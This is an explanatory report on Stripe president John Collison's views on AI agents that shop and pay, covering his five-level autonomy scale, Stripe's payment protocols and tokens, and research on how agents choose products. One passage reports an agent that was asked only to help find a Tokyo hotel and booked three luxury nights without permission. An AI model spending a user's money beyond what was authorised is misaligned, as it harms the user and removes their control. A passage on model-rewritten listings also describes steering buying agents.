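# John Collison's views on AI progress and agentic commerce

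## Who John Collison is and what he means by agentic commerce

John Collison is an Irish entrepreneur who cofounded Stripe with his brother Patrick and is its president. Stripe processes payments for businesses that sell over the internet, and also sells billing, tax and fraud-prevention software. More than five million businesses use Stripe, either directly or through other platforms. The company reports that it processed $1.9 trillion in payments in 2025, 34% more than in 2024 and equivalent to about 1.6% of world GDP. Collison also hosts Cheeky Pint, a podcast of long interviews with people from the technology business.

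In 2026, Collison argued in several public settings that agentic commerce is important. In agentic commerce, an AI agent carries out some or all of the steps of a purchase for a person or business. AI agents are systems that take actions, such as browsing, running code or paying, to carry out a task for someone.

Collison knows the payments business from the inside, but his company, Stripe, also has a direct financial interest in agentic commerce. It earns money on payments, so it gains if agents buy more and use its systems to do so. Stripe developed a standard with OpenAI for completing purchases inside AI applications, and its digital wallet, Link, pays for purchases by Meta's agent Muse. Yang reports in *Stripe’s AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge* that Stripe has taken a leading position in how such agents pay, which has made the card companies uneasy. When Stripe arranged in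 February 2026 for employees to sell shares at a valuation of $159 billion, Kareem Zaki of the investment firm Thrive Capital cited the company's "leadership in agentic commerce" as a reason to expect its lead to grow.

### Where his views are on record

The main sources are Stripe's annual letter for 2025 (published on 24 February 2026), his keynote at the company's Sessions conference in San Francisco at the end of April, a May interview on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, and his own remarks on Cheeky Pint.

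Both brothers signed the letter, so it is good evidence of what John Collison will put his name to and of what Stripe wants its customers to hear, but weaker evidence of how he would put the point himself. He did read the whole letter aloud for Cheeky Pint's *Stripe’s 2025 annual letter* (2026), and he loosened the wording as he went. In the written version, which Payments Dive quotes, the brothers mock "a utopian picture of autonomous agents planning and executing all your commerce". Aloud, Collison has the agents "running around, planning your whole life". Small changes like this suggest that he was comfortable with the argument.

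The Odd Lots interview is better evidence of Collison's individual thinking because he was answering questions alone, but the episode description makes a stronger claim than he reportedly did. The description of *Stripe's John Collison on How Agentic Commerce Will Reshape the Internet* credits him with the view that agents will "completely transform" online shopping. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, when he was asked in the interview whether this was one more reduction in checkout friction or something more fundamental, he answered "both" and emphasized reduced friction as the dependable near-term result.

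Joint interviews carry a different risk, because a careless quotation could easily attribute Patrick's words to John. For example, it was Patrick who said on The a16z Show, a venture capital firm's podcast, that people want "bespoke custom software made for you that moment". The opinions of guests on Cheeky Pint, which John hosts, are not evidence of his own views either. ATXP's *Ben Thompson on OpenAI, Commerce, and Ads* recounts an appearance in which Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, criticised OpenAI's approach to advertising in ChatGPT.

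The May interview appears to be Collison's latest extended statement on the subject. The best-known personal shopping agents came out in September or later, so readers can only infer from his definitions where they fall on his scale.

### "AI buying something for you"

Collison used that phrase to define agentic commerce on Odd Lots. In the letter, the brothers similarly treat it as a form of tool use, in which a model does more than answer from its training data. Other forms include searching the web, operating a browser and deploying code; in agentic commerce, the model buys things.

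Collison divides agentic commerce in two. On the consumer side, a shopper researches products in an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, then either completes the purchase or hands it to the model. In his example, someone shopping for a podcast microphone asks the AI to look into three or four options, chooses one partly by brand preference, and then has the AI buy it.

The business side consists of purchases by coding agents. To put a web application online, for example, an agent needs to register a domain name as its address and open an account with a hosting provider to run it. Both steps usually require a person to fill in a form and pay. On 30 April 2026 Stripe and the network company Cloudflare published a protocol that lets an agent open the account, register the domain and deploy the application without manual steps. Collison pointed to it as a working example.

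A buyer chooses a microphone by taste and will live with the choice, but a domain registration is an input to a larger job, and the customer who asked for a website may have no opinion about how it is done. Some people in the industry expect the second kind of purchase to dominate. Renbarger (2026) reports in *Early Optimism Reigns on Agentic Commerce + Personal Agents* that Ilan Zerbib, founder of the startup Sapiom, argued at a San Francisco conference in September that most of the volume would come from agents paying for software and data services rather than from consumers booking trips.

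"AI buying something for you" is a broad definition. It covers both an agent that types a card number into a form and one that decides unprompted what a household needs. A claim that agentic commerce has arrived or failed therefore means little unless we know which kind the speaker has in mind. The Collisons proposed a scale to distinguish them.

### The five levels

The scale in the annual letter runs from form-filling to anticipation, and most of it uses the same example, buying back-to-school supplies for a child. The levels differ in whether the customer or the agent searches, chooses, confirms the purchase and submits the payment. The money is the customer's at every level.

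At level one, form-filling, the person finds and chooses a product, then sends the agent its web address. The instruction to buy serves as the confirmation. The agent makes no decisions and only enters the payment and shipping details, clicks the buy button and sends back a receipt.

Level two is descriptive search. Instead of typing product names, the parent tells the agent that a third grader in Chicago needs pencils, notebooks, a lunchbox and clothes that are not itchy or tight, that he likes tennis and the film *KPop Demon Hunters*, and that school starts in late August. The agent searches and has to reason about Chicago's weather, fabrics, sizes, durability, reviews and delivery times together. The parent chooses from the results and confirms.

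The Collisons do not say who pays at level two, though the natural reading is that the agent fills in the forms as before. Allison Xu, presenting the levels for Stripe at Sessions two months later, had the agent pay and do some of the choosing as well. In Stripe's *Agentic commerce under the hood*, Xu describes a dress and the agent will "recommend and buy something for me". In practice, the agent often handles the search but not the payment. EMARKETER's *Stripe appraises agentic commerce landscape in 2025 annual letter* forecasts that 95% of the online sales that AI platforms drive in 2026 will finish on the merchant's own site. A shopper who searches with an agent but checks out on the merchant's site has level two without level one, so the levels do not have to arrive in order.

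Level three, persistence, adds memory. The parent now asks only for back-to-school clothes for Bobby, and the agent already has a record of his sizes, his dislikes and the family's past purchases. It searches and narrows the options. The parent still chooses among them and clicks to confirm every purchase, and then the agent pays.

Level four, delegation, changes the parent's role more than any earlier level. The parent tells the agent to "get the back-to-school shopping done and keep it under $400", and the agent searches, weighs the trade-offs, chooses and pays. The parent sets only the budget and doesn't confirm individual items. Collison says this level is what most people mean by agentic commerce, and he compares the trust it requires to the trust one places in a partner. The comparison is apt because a budget limits how much the agent can spend but does little to stop it from buying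 the wrong things, such as itchy sweaters.

At level five, anticipation, the parent does not ask for anything. The agent has access to the school calendar, the child's preferences and the family's usual spending. It decides when to shop, then searches, chooses and pays. The parent receives a notification listing what the agent has already bought.

In his reading of the letter, Collison said agentic commerce had been "a bit overhyped too early", and he offered the levels as a way to build up the idea in small pieces. He said the industry in February 2026 was "right on the edge of levels maybe one and two". Some summaries overstated this; EMARKETER, for example, took Stripe to be saying that AI could already serve shoppers at both levels. Collison expected the pace to increase but declined to forecast where things would stand at the end of the year.

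### The personal agents of autumn 2026

By then companies had begun selling personal agents that could shop and pay. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September. Sataua (2026) reports in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* that Muse can remember what a user has told it, search for products, go through a checkout and pay through Stripe's Link once the user has approved the total. Muse reached the UK in November. There too, the user must approve each purchase, even after connecting the store and saving a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026).

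OpenAI announced its agents, called Dots, at the end of September and on 13 November gave them a way to pay. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet that is available at first to Pro subscribers in the United States and requires a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan, and the card network issues a substitute card number so that the agent never sees the real one.

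| | Searches | Chooses | Confirms | Submits payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, form-filling | Person | Person | Person, by telling the agent to buy | Agent |
| Level 2, descriptive search | Agent | Person | Person | Agent, or person on the seller's site |
| Level 3, persistence | Agent, using memory | Person | Person, every time | Agent |
| Level 4, delegation | Agent | Agent | No one; person sets a budget first | Agent |
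| Level 5, anticipation | Agent, unprompted | Agent | No one; person hears afterwards | Agent |
| Muse | Agent, using memory | Agent can propose an order; person can change it | Person, every time | Agent |
| Dots with ChatGPT Wallet | Agent | Agent can propose items; person reviews them | Person, every time | Agent |

Muse fits level three best because it has memory, while its approval rule keeps it out of level four. The fit is imperfect because the Collisons' level-three shopper picks from a set of options, whereas Muse can return a finished order for the shopper to accept or correct. This makes the approval step matter more than a click on "confirm" suggests, since, as GeekRadar points out, the total can look plausible even when the shoe size is wrong. Dots purchases belong at level two or three, depending on how much the agent remembers from earlier conversations.

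Neither company offers general delegation for shopping under these rules, though OpenAI intends to. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods, which closely matches the description of level four. Customers may be slower to move. In a *Vogue Business* survey cited by Sataua, only 31% of respondents said they would outsource shopping to an agent that understood their taste and purchase history. The question nearly amounts to asking whether people who already have level three want level four. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, described a similar gap in September, saying that consumers had been quicker to adopt AI for shopping than for paying, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments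 Haven’t* (2026).

The levels describe what a person has authorised, but an agent can exceed that. Zerbib told the September conference that he had asked his agent to help find a good hotel in Tokyo, and it booked three nights at a luxury property without his permission. His request was level two, but the agent made a level-four purchase even though he hadn't set the budget that level four assumes.

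### A standing order that the agent may change

Repeating purchases are harder to place on the scale when they involve new decisions. An ordinary subscription is easy, because the seller sends the same box every month. But suppose a parent tells an agent in August to keep a child supplied with lunchbox food and stationery for the year, at no more than $60 an order, and lets it change brands, quantities and delivery dates.

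The agent relies on memory, as at level three, and chooses and pays within a limit without asking, as at level four. By November, parcels are arriving that the parent did not request that week, with a notification afterwards, which is how the Collisons describe level five. Level four is the better reading of the whole arrangement, even though its most autonomous feature fits level five, because the parent gave an instruction and a budget, and at level five no one prompts the agent. This reading is awkward, though, because a single instruction given in August could authorize years of purchases that would all still count as level four.

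The scale does not measure how long permission lasts. The $400 budget in the letter covers a single errand, which ends when the shopping is done. A $60 cap on each order does not limit the total. Weekly orders at the cap would come to $3,120 over a year, and an agent free to change the schedule could order twice a week and spend $6,240 without breaking a rule. The parent would need a monthly ceiling, an end date and a list of changes the agent must ask about first. OpenAI's planned limits on categories and time periods would provide part of that.

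Meta separates permission to search from permission to buy. A standing request in Muse can keep the agent searching for days, even after the chat ends, but the shopper must approve each purchase. The lunchbox order therefore stays at level three, and the parent with weekly deliveries would have to approve 52 orders a year.

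## Why he expects AI agents to do more of the buying

Collison's argument starts with checkout, which he described on Odd Lots as moving from credit cards to the web forms of early online shops, and then to wallets such as Apple Pay, Google Pay and Stripe's Link. He argued that the next step is for an agent to fill in the form. PPC Land quotes him as saying, "In the history of technology, the lower friction option tends to win out."

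His second premise is that keyword search is "ridiculous" for anything except a book or DVD whose title the shopper already knows. He gave the example of furniture for a gap in a room. A shopper can tell an assistant the maximum width and height in a sentence, but can't easily type those requirements into a search box. He had made the same point in January about a winter jacket, in a conversation that Thompson published as *An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison*. He said no existing search page lets a buyer enter the temperature where they will wear the jacket.

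If both premises hold, people will research products in an AI application and then let it complete the purchase. But a shopper could use the application's better search and still prefer to pay at the store.

In PYMNTS's *Stripe President Says Shoppers Want to Leave Mundane Tasks to AI* (2026), Collison expects agents to buy things like recipe ingredients and travel adapters, while people keep the parts they enjoy, such as scrolling through clothes or planning a vacation. He also expects small brands to gain, because models have "read the whole internet" and can find good products that rank low on the big shopping sites. To benefit, a seller needs to appear in the text that models learn from and to have live connections, which Stripe sells, to confirm price, stock and size.

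### Instant Checkout

Instant Checkout was the first large test of paying inside an AI application. OpenAI launched it in ChatGPT on 29 September 2025 with Etsy sellers and promised to add Shopify sellers later. Two weeks later, Walmart (2025) announced that its customers would be able to "simply chat and buy". Its chief executive, Doug McMillon, predicted the end of the search bar and the long list of results, much as Collison does. Walmart offered about 200,000 products through the feature from November, according to Search Engine Land's *Walmart*.

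In March 2026 Daniel Danker, who runs product and design at Walmart, told WIRED that conversion was three times lower when shoppers checked out inside ChatGPT than when they were sent to Walmart's website (Axios, *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results*, 2026).

That ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because Walmart compared two selections of products that may have differed in price or type, rather than running an experiment. Accounts also differ on whom Walmart counted. Briefly's *Why Walmart and OpenAI Are Shaking Up Their Agentic Shopping Deal* defines conversion as the share of users who buy an item that ChatGPT has shown them. Search Engine Land describes the comparison group as users who clicked through to Walmart's site. If Search Engine Land is right, part of the gap would have appeared even if both checkouts were equally good, because users who clicked through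 had already shown some interest.

Danker blamed Instant Checkout itself, which sold items one at a time, and said shoppers feared they would receive "five boxes" when they wanted one. According to SureBright (2026), a vendor that sells to online merchants, he had already called it the "most rudimentary" form of the experience at a conference on 4 March and said it would be gone within a month. Walmart replaced Instant Checkout with its own assistant, Sparky, which runs inside ChatGPT and connects to the shopper's Walmart account, loyalty benefits and payment method.

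OpenAI also changed course: it moved checkout into retailers' own apps within ChatGPT, as AI News' *Why Walmart and OpenAI Are Shaking Up Their Agentic Shopping Deal* (2026) describes, and focused on helping people find products. 8th & Walton's *Walmart Deepens ChatGPT Shopping* goes further, reporting that OpenAI decided to end Instant Checkout.

The thin selection of products may have contributed. Gharib wrote in Stripe's *Introducing the Agentic Commerce Suite* that a seller could need up to six months of work to support each new AI agent, which would help explain why the selection was thin. But a thin selection doesn't explain why people were less likely to buy the items ChatGPT did show them, so Danker's account fits the conversion figure better.

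Walmart's experience is a weak test of the friction premise. In January Collison had argued for agent checkout by comparing it with clicking around "a site you've never been to before". Walmart's regular customers have usually saved an address and a card on its site, so Instant Checkout spared them little typing and made them give up their basket. Small Etsy and Shopify sellers would make a fairer test.

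Walmart's experience shows, however, that the premise is vague about what counts as friction. If friction is anything that puts a buyer off, including worry about receiving five parcels, then the lower-friction option wins by definition and the premise can't be used to predict anything. If it means only form-filling, then the lower-friction option did worse at Walmart, contrary to the premise.

PPC Land's account of the May interview doesn't include a response from Collison to the Walmart figure. The closest thing to a response from Stripe came in August from William Gaybrick, its president of product. Shopifreaks' *Stripe president Will Gaybrick says checkout pages will go away* (2026) reports that he conceded agentic commerce had not yet had a breakout moment, but still expected checkout pages to disappear once agents do the buying.

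### Brands and advertising

Joe Weisenthal, one of the Odd Lots hosts, asked Collison whether agents would end advertising as the main source of money on the consumer internet. Collison gave two reasons why they would not. The first was that people stay involved in the purchase, as his microphone buyer does. "Brand affinity really matters in that world," he said.

His second reason rested on a distinction between directed and undirected commerce. In directed commerce, shoppers know what they want and search for it, and he accepted that advertising to these shoppers may move from Google's results to AI applications. Undirected commerce happens when someone scrolls through Instagram with no plan to buy and sees an ad for something they like. He thought agents were unlikely to displace those ads.

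Collison expects agents to take over mainly the purchases people don't care much about, where brand affinity does little to protect established brands. One of his examples of a mundane purchase is a travel adapter. Suppose a traveller with no favourite brand tells an agent to buy one that works in Ireland and costs less than $20. In this directed purchase, the traveller sets only the destination and the price limit, and the agent picks the adapter. Even if the traveller has to approve the order, an unfamiliar name at a reasonable price gives them no reason to refuse.

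Thompson had pressed him on this in January. He argued that if agents do exhaustive research for everyone, sellers will face near-perfect competition, and qualities that no one can measure will lose their value. Collison answered that online shopping had already produced cheap, anonymous goods of good quality. "There's no soul in an Amazon Basics power adapter," he said. "And that's fine." That may be fine for buyers, but Collison is conceding that brands matter less in the same categories he wants to hand to agents.

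Danny Smith, who leads Stripe's agentic commerce architects, makes a stronger claim. In Constellation Research's *How Stripe sees agentic commerce developing* (2026), he calls agents "brutally honest shoppers" and says fashion banners don't distract them.

### How agents choose

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store to test how agents shop. It displayed eight listings in two rows of four, drawn from categories such as toothpaste, staplers and fitness watches. The researchers told each agent that the shopper had no particular requirements, so the agent had to pick the brand, as in the adapter example.

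For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts, and labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". Because they assigned the labels at random, they could measure each label's effect separately from the product's quality.

They then fitted a standard model of choice, the conditional logit. Every product *j* gets a score *U*, which adds up the effects of its position, labels, price, rating and reviews, and the agent's probability of choosing it is

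P(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*U*ₖ)

where the sum runs over all eight products. The scores also show what a label is worth in money. For Claude Sonnet 4, "Overall Pick" adds 1.060 to a product's score, while each unit of the logarithm of price subtracts 1.623. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.653, and exp(0.653) is about 1.92. A seller with the label could therefore charge 92% more and keep the same chance of a sale.

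The table shows what happens to a product that starts with a 10% chance of selection.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Smith is partly right, since all three models were less likely to choose a product if it was sponsored. But position influenced them heavily. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the left-hand column. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Since sellers buy sponsored listings largely to get a better position, advertising could survive even when the agent picks the brand. That supports Collison's conclusion,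 though for a reason unrelated to brand affinity.

The results also support his claim about constraints. When the researchers specified a budget, a color or a brand, the newest models almost always followed the instruction. The agents did worse when they had to notice an advantage on their own. When one of several otherwise identical products had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 missed it 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 missed it 15.1% of the time.

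Sellers can exploit these habits. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. Average market share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Most rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. This complicates Collison's hope for small brands, because sellers may gain simply by writing better listings.

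All three models date from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer outright mistakes, since error rates in the study fell from one generation to the next. Position bias may be harder to remove. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash only moved the bias from the bottom row to the top. The study had no human comparison group, and people favor the top of a page too, so it doesn't show that agents choose worse than their owners would.

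### The wager on agent interfaces

Weisenthal also asked whether businesses would build special interfaces for agents or whether models would learn to use ordinary websites with a virtual mouse and keyboard. Collison said Stripe was working on special interfaces, turning its dashboard and merchants' sites into text that models can read. He acknowledged that this was a bet, since the work would be redundant if models became good at using ordinary websites within two or three years. He thought it worth doing anyway, because shoppers in an AI application will choose an option with a "Buy Now" button over one that requires a visit to a website.

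By autumn, agents were already shopping on ordinary sites. The assistant in Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for its next step. Stripe now advises sellers to begin by letting browser agents such as Muse and Instinct buy from their normal checkout page.

Stripe has responded by improving the checkout page for agents. *How Stripe is designing Checkout for AI agents* (Mecozzi and Kaliski, 22 September 2026) describes its work with WebMCP, which lets a web page offer an agent a set of structured actions so that the agent doesn't have to search for the right boxes and buttons. According to Stripe's *Agentic commerce*, this makes checkout 39% faster for agents, and 98% of the time they get through without a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to stop bots). The first figure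 implies that agents could already use the ordinary page, only more slowly. Neither figure measures the share of attempted purchases that end with the right product at the right price.

Some of this work would still be needed even if agents got better at browsing. According to material from the developer conference AI Engineer (2026), an agent in a browser has to infer whether its click on "Pay" worked, and a familiar-looking page doesn't prove who the seller is. A structured interface can confirm both the payment and the seller's identity directly, but it can't fix an agent's judgment. When Allouah and colleagues repeated their experiment with a plain text list instead of the web page, the position bias remained.

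### Sellers who refuse

An agent that can use any website can also shop at stores that never agreed to serve it. Amazon sued Perplexity over this in November 2025, and in March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that order on 4 August.

The decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers, because the federal law against hacking applies to a person who does so without authorization. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the court considered the assistant a tool and the user the person accessing Amazon. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send back instructions, which the judges did not consider the same as entering Amazon's systems. Amazon's claim under California law failed for the same reason.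 On 10 September, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to have Perplexity barred, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Perplexity's victory is narrow. The judges confined their ruling to the facts before them (Retail Insight Network, *US court overturns Amazon injunction*) and sent the case back to the district court. Amazon can still set terms of service for its own site. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

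Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's pages. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods.

PPC Land interprets Collison as believing that the difference in friction will decide the outcome whether or not individual retailers welcome it. Amazon's block is a problem for that view, because a retailer can put the friction back. When an agent gets a warning on Amazon, the shopper has to do the shopping themselves or go elsewhere, and many will stay with Amazon. A small shop that needs new customers has much less reason to turn an agent away.

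Amazon does not oppose AI shopping as such, either. In May it put its own agent, Alexa for Shopping, into its main search bar. The Next Web's *Stripe’s John Collison says agentic commerce will completely transform online shopping* (2026) interprets this as an attempt to keep purchases on Amazon before outside agents capture them. Walmart has made a milder version of the same choice by letting ChatGPT bring in shoppers but keeping the checkout itself.

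### Signs of growth

Use of AI for shopping is clearly growing, but most of the Western evidence is about store visits and the products on offer. In Stripe's *Beyond checkout*, a speaker cites an Adobe report that traffic from AI rose 393% year on year in the first quarter of 2026. That figure measures how people arrive at a store, and many of them then pay in the usual way. Agents that can pay arrived in the autumn, and people were sending Muse to Amazon within two weeks of its launch, but none of this evidence shows how many purchases agents complete.

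The largest count of actual transactions comes from China, where Alipay processed 120 million transactions by AI agents in one week in February 2026, according to The Next Web. Alibaba has connected its Qwen assistant to the more than four billion products on Taobao, its shopping site. Chinese super-apps combine search, payment and delivery, so an agent can finish a purchase without leaving the app. Collison's friction argument has its best support in China, where agents seldom have to deal with stores that want to block them.

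## How Stripe lets agents pay and detects fraud

Stripe and OpenAI published the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025, alongside Instant Checkout. ACP is an open standard that lets AI applications and sellers complete purchases. Stripe (2025) said ACP would work across AI agents and that sellers could adopt it even if another company processed their payments.

### One purchase from start to finish

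Suppose a parent asks an AI application to find a lunchbox. The seller has already sent the application a product feed, a file listing its products with descriptions and prices. Worldpay, a rival payment processor, lists sending this feed as the first step in its ACP instructions. The application searches the feed and shows the parent some options.

When the parent chooses one, the application opens a checkout session by sending the item and delivery address to the seller. The seller's servers send back a cart totaling $10, with $7.50 for the lunchbox, $1.90 for delivery and 60 cents in tax. According to the Agentic Commerce Protocol website, the seller must return the full cart in every response, so the application doesn't have to estimate the price.

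The parent checks the total, picks a card and confirms. The application then asks Stripe for a Shared Payment Token, a credential that lets one seller charge the card within set limits. The request specifies the seller, the amount and the payment method, according to Stripe's *Build your checkout flow for agentic commerce*. The application passes the token to the seller, which decides on its own servers whether to accept the order, according to the processor Worldline. If the seller accepts, it charges the card through its processor, creates the order and sends the application a link to it. Updates on shipping, delivery and any refund follow.

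According to Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Agentic commerce in production*, the seller's name appears on the card statement, and the seller handles refunds and disputed charges. The protocol's *Architecture* also makes the seller responsible for prices, stock and delivery. The AI application must interpret what the buyer wants and collect the payment details, and the payment processor must enforce the spending limit.

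The seller sees the order, the address, and the card's brand and last four digits. Stripe sees the card, the seller, and the amount. Only the application sees the conversation, so neither the seller nor Stripe can tell whether the lunchbox is the one the parent asked for.

### What the token can and cannot stop

The sample token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object* happens to fit this purchase. Its maximum amount is listed as 1000, which means $10.00 because Stripe counts US dollars in cents. It expires 24 hours after it is created.

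| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| The seller charges $10.00 within 24 hours | Succeeds, and uses up the token |
| The seller tries to charge $12.00 | Fails, because it exceeds the maximum |
| A different shop tries to use the token | Fails, because the token names one seller |
| The seller tries to charge 36 hours later | Fails, because the token has expired |
| The application revokes the token before the charge | Fails |
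| The agent chose a lunchbox too small for the child's lunch | Succeeds |
| The agent chose a fraudulent shop and issued the token to it | Succeeds |

When Allison Xu introduced these limits at Stripe's Sessions conference, she said the company didn't want agents to "go rogue with our money". But the agent sets the limits, so although they stop a seller or thief from misusing the token afterwards, they do much less to stop an agent that has made a bad choice.

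The token doesn't enforce the shopper's budget either. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent sets each token's maximum to match the transaction total. On the Collisons' $400 back-to-school errand, an agent could buy from nine shops at $45 each, issue nine valid tokens and spend $405. To prevent this, the application has to keep a running total, and the parent has to trust that the total is correct. The agent can also choose whether to set a time limit, since Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* requires a currency and a maximum amount but makes the expiry optional.

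### ACP beside Google's standard

ACP remained in use after Instant Checkout ended, and Forkast reports that Microsoft's Copilot Checkout uses it. OpenAI, Stripe and Meta maintain the protocol, and its stable version dates from 17 April, according to xpay's *ACP — Agentic Commerce Protocol*. Adyen, one of Stripe's main competitors, also supports the protocol. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported in March that the installment lenders Affirm and Klarna had adopted Stripe's tokens.

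By then ACP had a large rival, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google launched in January 2026 with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) describes the problem UCP addresses: connecting 50 AI applications to 50 retailers individually takes 2,500 custom links. Under UCP, each retailer publishes one profile at a standard web address, listing the functions and payment methods it supports. Each agent presents its own profile, and the retailer's system identifies what the two profiles have in common. The 50 applications and 50 retailers then need 100 pieces of software in total.

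UCP started with a broader scope than ACP. AAIF describes UCP as covering the larger shopping process, whereas ACP completes a purchase inside a conversation. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* now lists catalog browsing and carts among ACP's functions, so the difference has narrowed.

Stripe supports both standards. It endorsed UCP at the launch and joined its steering council on 24 April, along with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. In the announcement, Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) described the industry as "converging on UCP as the single open standard", an odd position for Stripe to support because it also maintains ACP. In October Stripe joined another effort, led by Meta and the AI company Sierra, to standardize how personal agents deal with businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026).

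Stripe has little reason to favor one protocol, because its Agentic Commerce Suite lets a seller use both ACP and UCP through a single integration, and Stripe can earn money from either. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that several protocols will survive as layers of one system, and warns merchants against waiting for one to win. Adoption may still be low. According to a caption in Rijo's September article, only 26 sites had adopted UCP.

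Collison bases his case for common standards on a comparison with the web of the mid-1990s. In the annual letter, which he read on Cheeky Pint, the brothers recall that no one knew then which protocols or companies would last. They argue that agentic commerce depends on "universal interoperability", and that unless companies work together, the industry can't move through the five levels and agents will end up in "walled gardens".

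The comparison leaves out permission. Anyone could publish a web page in 1995, and any browser could open it. ACP is open in that anyone may use the specification, but according to its website, merchants decide which agents to accept and each AI platform decides which merchants to admit. In the demonstration at Sessions, a seller applied with one click to appear in Copilot, then had to wait for Microsoft's approval. A shared protocol makes connecting easier, but it would not have made Amazon accept Muse.

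### Payments too small for people

ACP suits purchases that a person confirms. For smaller, more frequent purchases, Stripe offers machine payments, which let developers charge an agent for a single request to their software. Agents pay in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar.

Stripe built its agent payments on a standard called x402, according to The Block's *Stripe co-founder predicts 'torrent' of AI agent commerce powered by stablecoins* (2026). The name refers to 402, the web's code for "payment required". When an agent requests data from a server, the server replies with the code and a price. The agent pays, then repeats the request with proof of payment. The money moves as USDC, a dollar stablecoin, on Base, a blockchain from the crypto exchange Coinbase.

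Very small payments have mostly failed with people, partly because card fees usually include a fixed amount that can be larger than the price. Another reason is that deciding whether a two-cent article is worth buying takes attention worth more than two cents. An agent can make that decision thousands of times without interrupting anyone.

Someone still has to decide how much the agent may spend. An agent that makes 5,000 requests at a fifth of a cent each spends $10, and nobody will read 5,000 receipts to check whether the money was well spent.

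In their letter, the Collisons predict that agents "will most likely soon be responsible for most internet transactions". They are counting transactions, not dollars. If an agent makes those 5,000 requests while its owner buys one sofa, the agent accounts for nearly all the transactions but very little of the spending. The forecast could therefore come true even if people still do almost all of their own shopping.

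The brothers add that agents will probably need blockchains that can handle more than a million transactions a second, or even a billion. Bitcoin handles fewer than ten a second. Stripe was processing about 50,000 a minute in 2025, or roughly 830 a second, so a million a second would be about 1,200 times its rate.

Stripe's answer is Tempo, a blockchain for payments that it developed with the crypto investment firm Paradigm and unveiled in September 2025. Existing blockchains mix payments with speculative trading. According to the letter, a trading frenzy on one of them delayed a customer's payouts by 12 hours and raised transaction fees 35-fold. Tempo reserves capacity for payments and settles them in under a second.

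Tempo was still on a test network when the letter appeared in February 2026. The Collisons call it well suited to agents and very small payments, but the companies they name were testing it for payouts, remittances and embedded finance, none of which needs an agent. They also write that stablecoin payments doubled to about $400 billion in 2025 and that around 60% of that was between businesses, but they don't estimate how much came from agents.

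Collison was just as confident in a podcast interview that month, predicting a "torrent of agentic commerce" and saying that stablecoins and fast blockchains would handle much of it. The Block, reporting on the interview, described an agent that had misread its instructions and sent its entire holding of a novelty cryptocurrency to a stranger on social media. A Shared Payment Token would have limited that loss to the amount of one transaction, and a cardholder could have disputed the charge. Blockchain transfers generally can't be reversed, so an agent with its own wallet needs stricter limits than one with a card.

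### The Payments Foundation Model

Stripe also has to decide which payments are fraudulent. In 2025 it announced the Payments Foundation Model, a general model trained on tens of billions of transactions. The Stack quotes Gautam Kedia, who leads applied machine learning at Stripe, as saying it hadn't been obvious that the methods behind language models would work for payments. Payments have something like a grammar, he said, but fewer distinct "tokens" than language and less context.

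Emily Sands, Stripe's head of data and AI, described the model's design in The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*. Stripe hid parts of the payment data and trained the first version to predict them. This is a form of self-supervised learning, which doesn't require anyone to label the examples first. A second round of training taught the model to place similar payments close together.

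The result is a vector for each payment, a list of numbers that Sands compares to a latitude and longitude. The vector reflects the card, the type of merchant and the internet address, as well as activity involving the card, device and merchant in the preceding minutes. Smaller models then use the vectors for particular jobs. They have to be small because Stripe has only tens of milliseconds to judge a charge.

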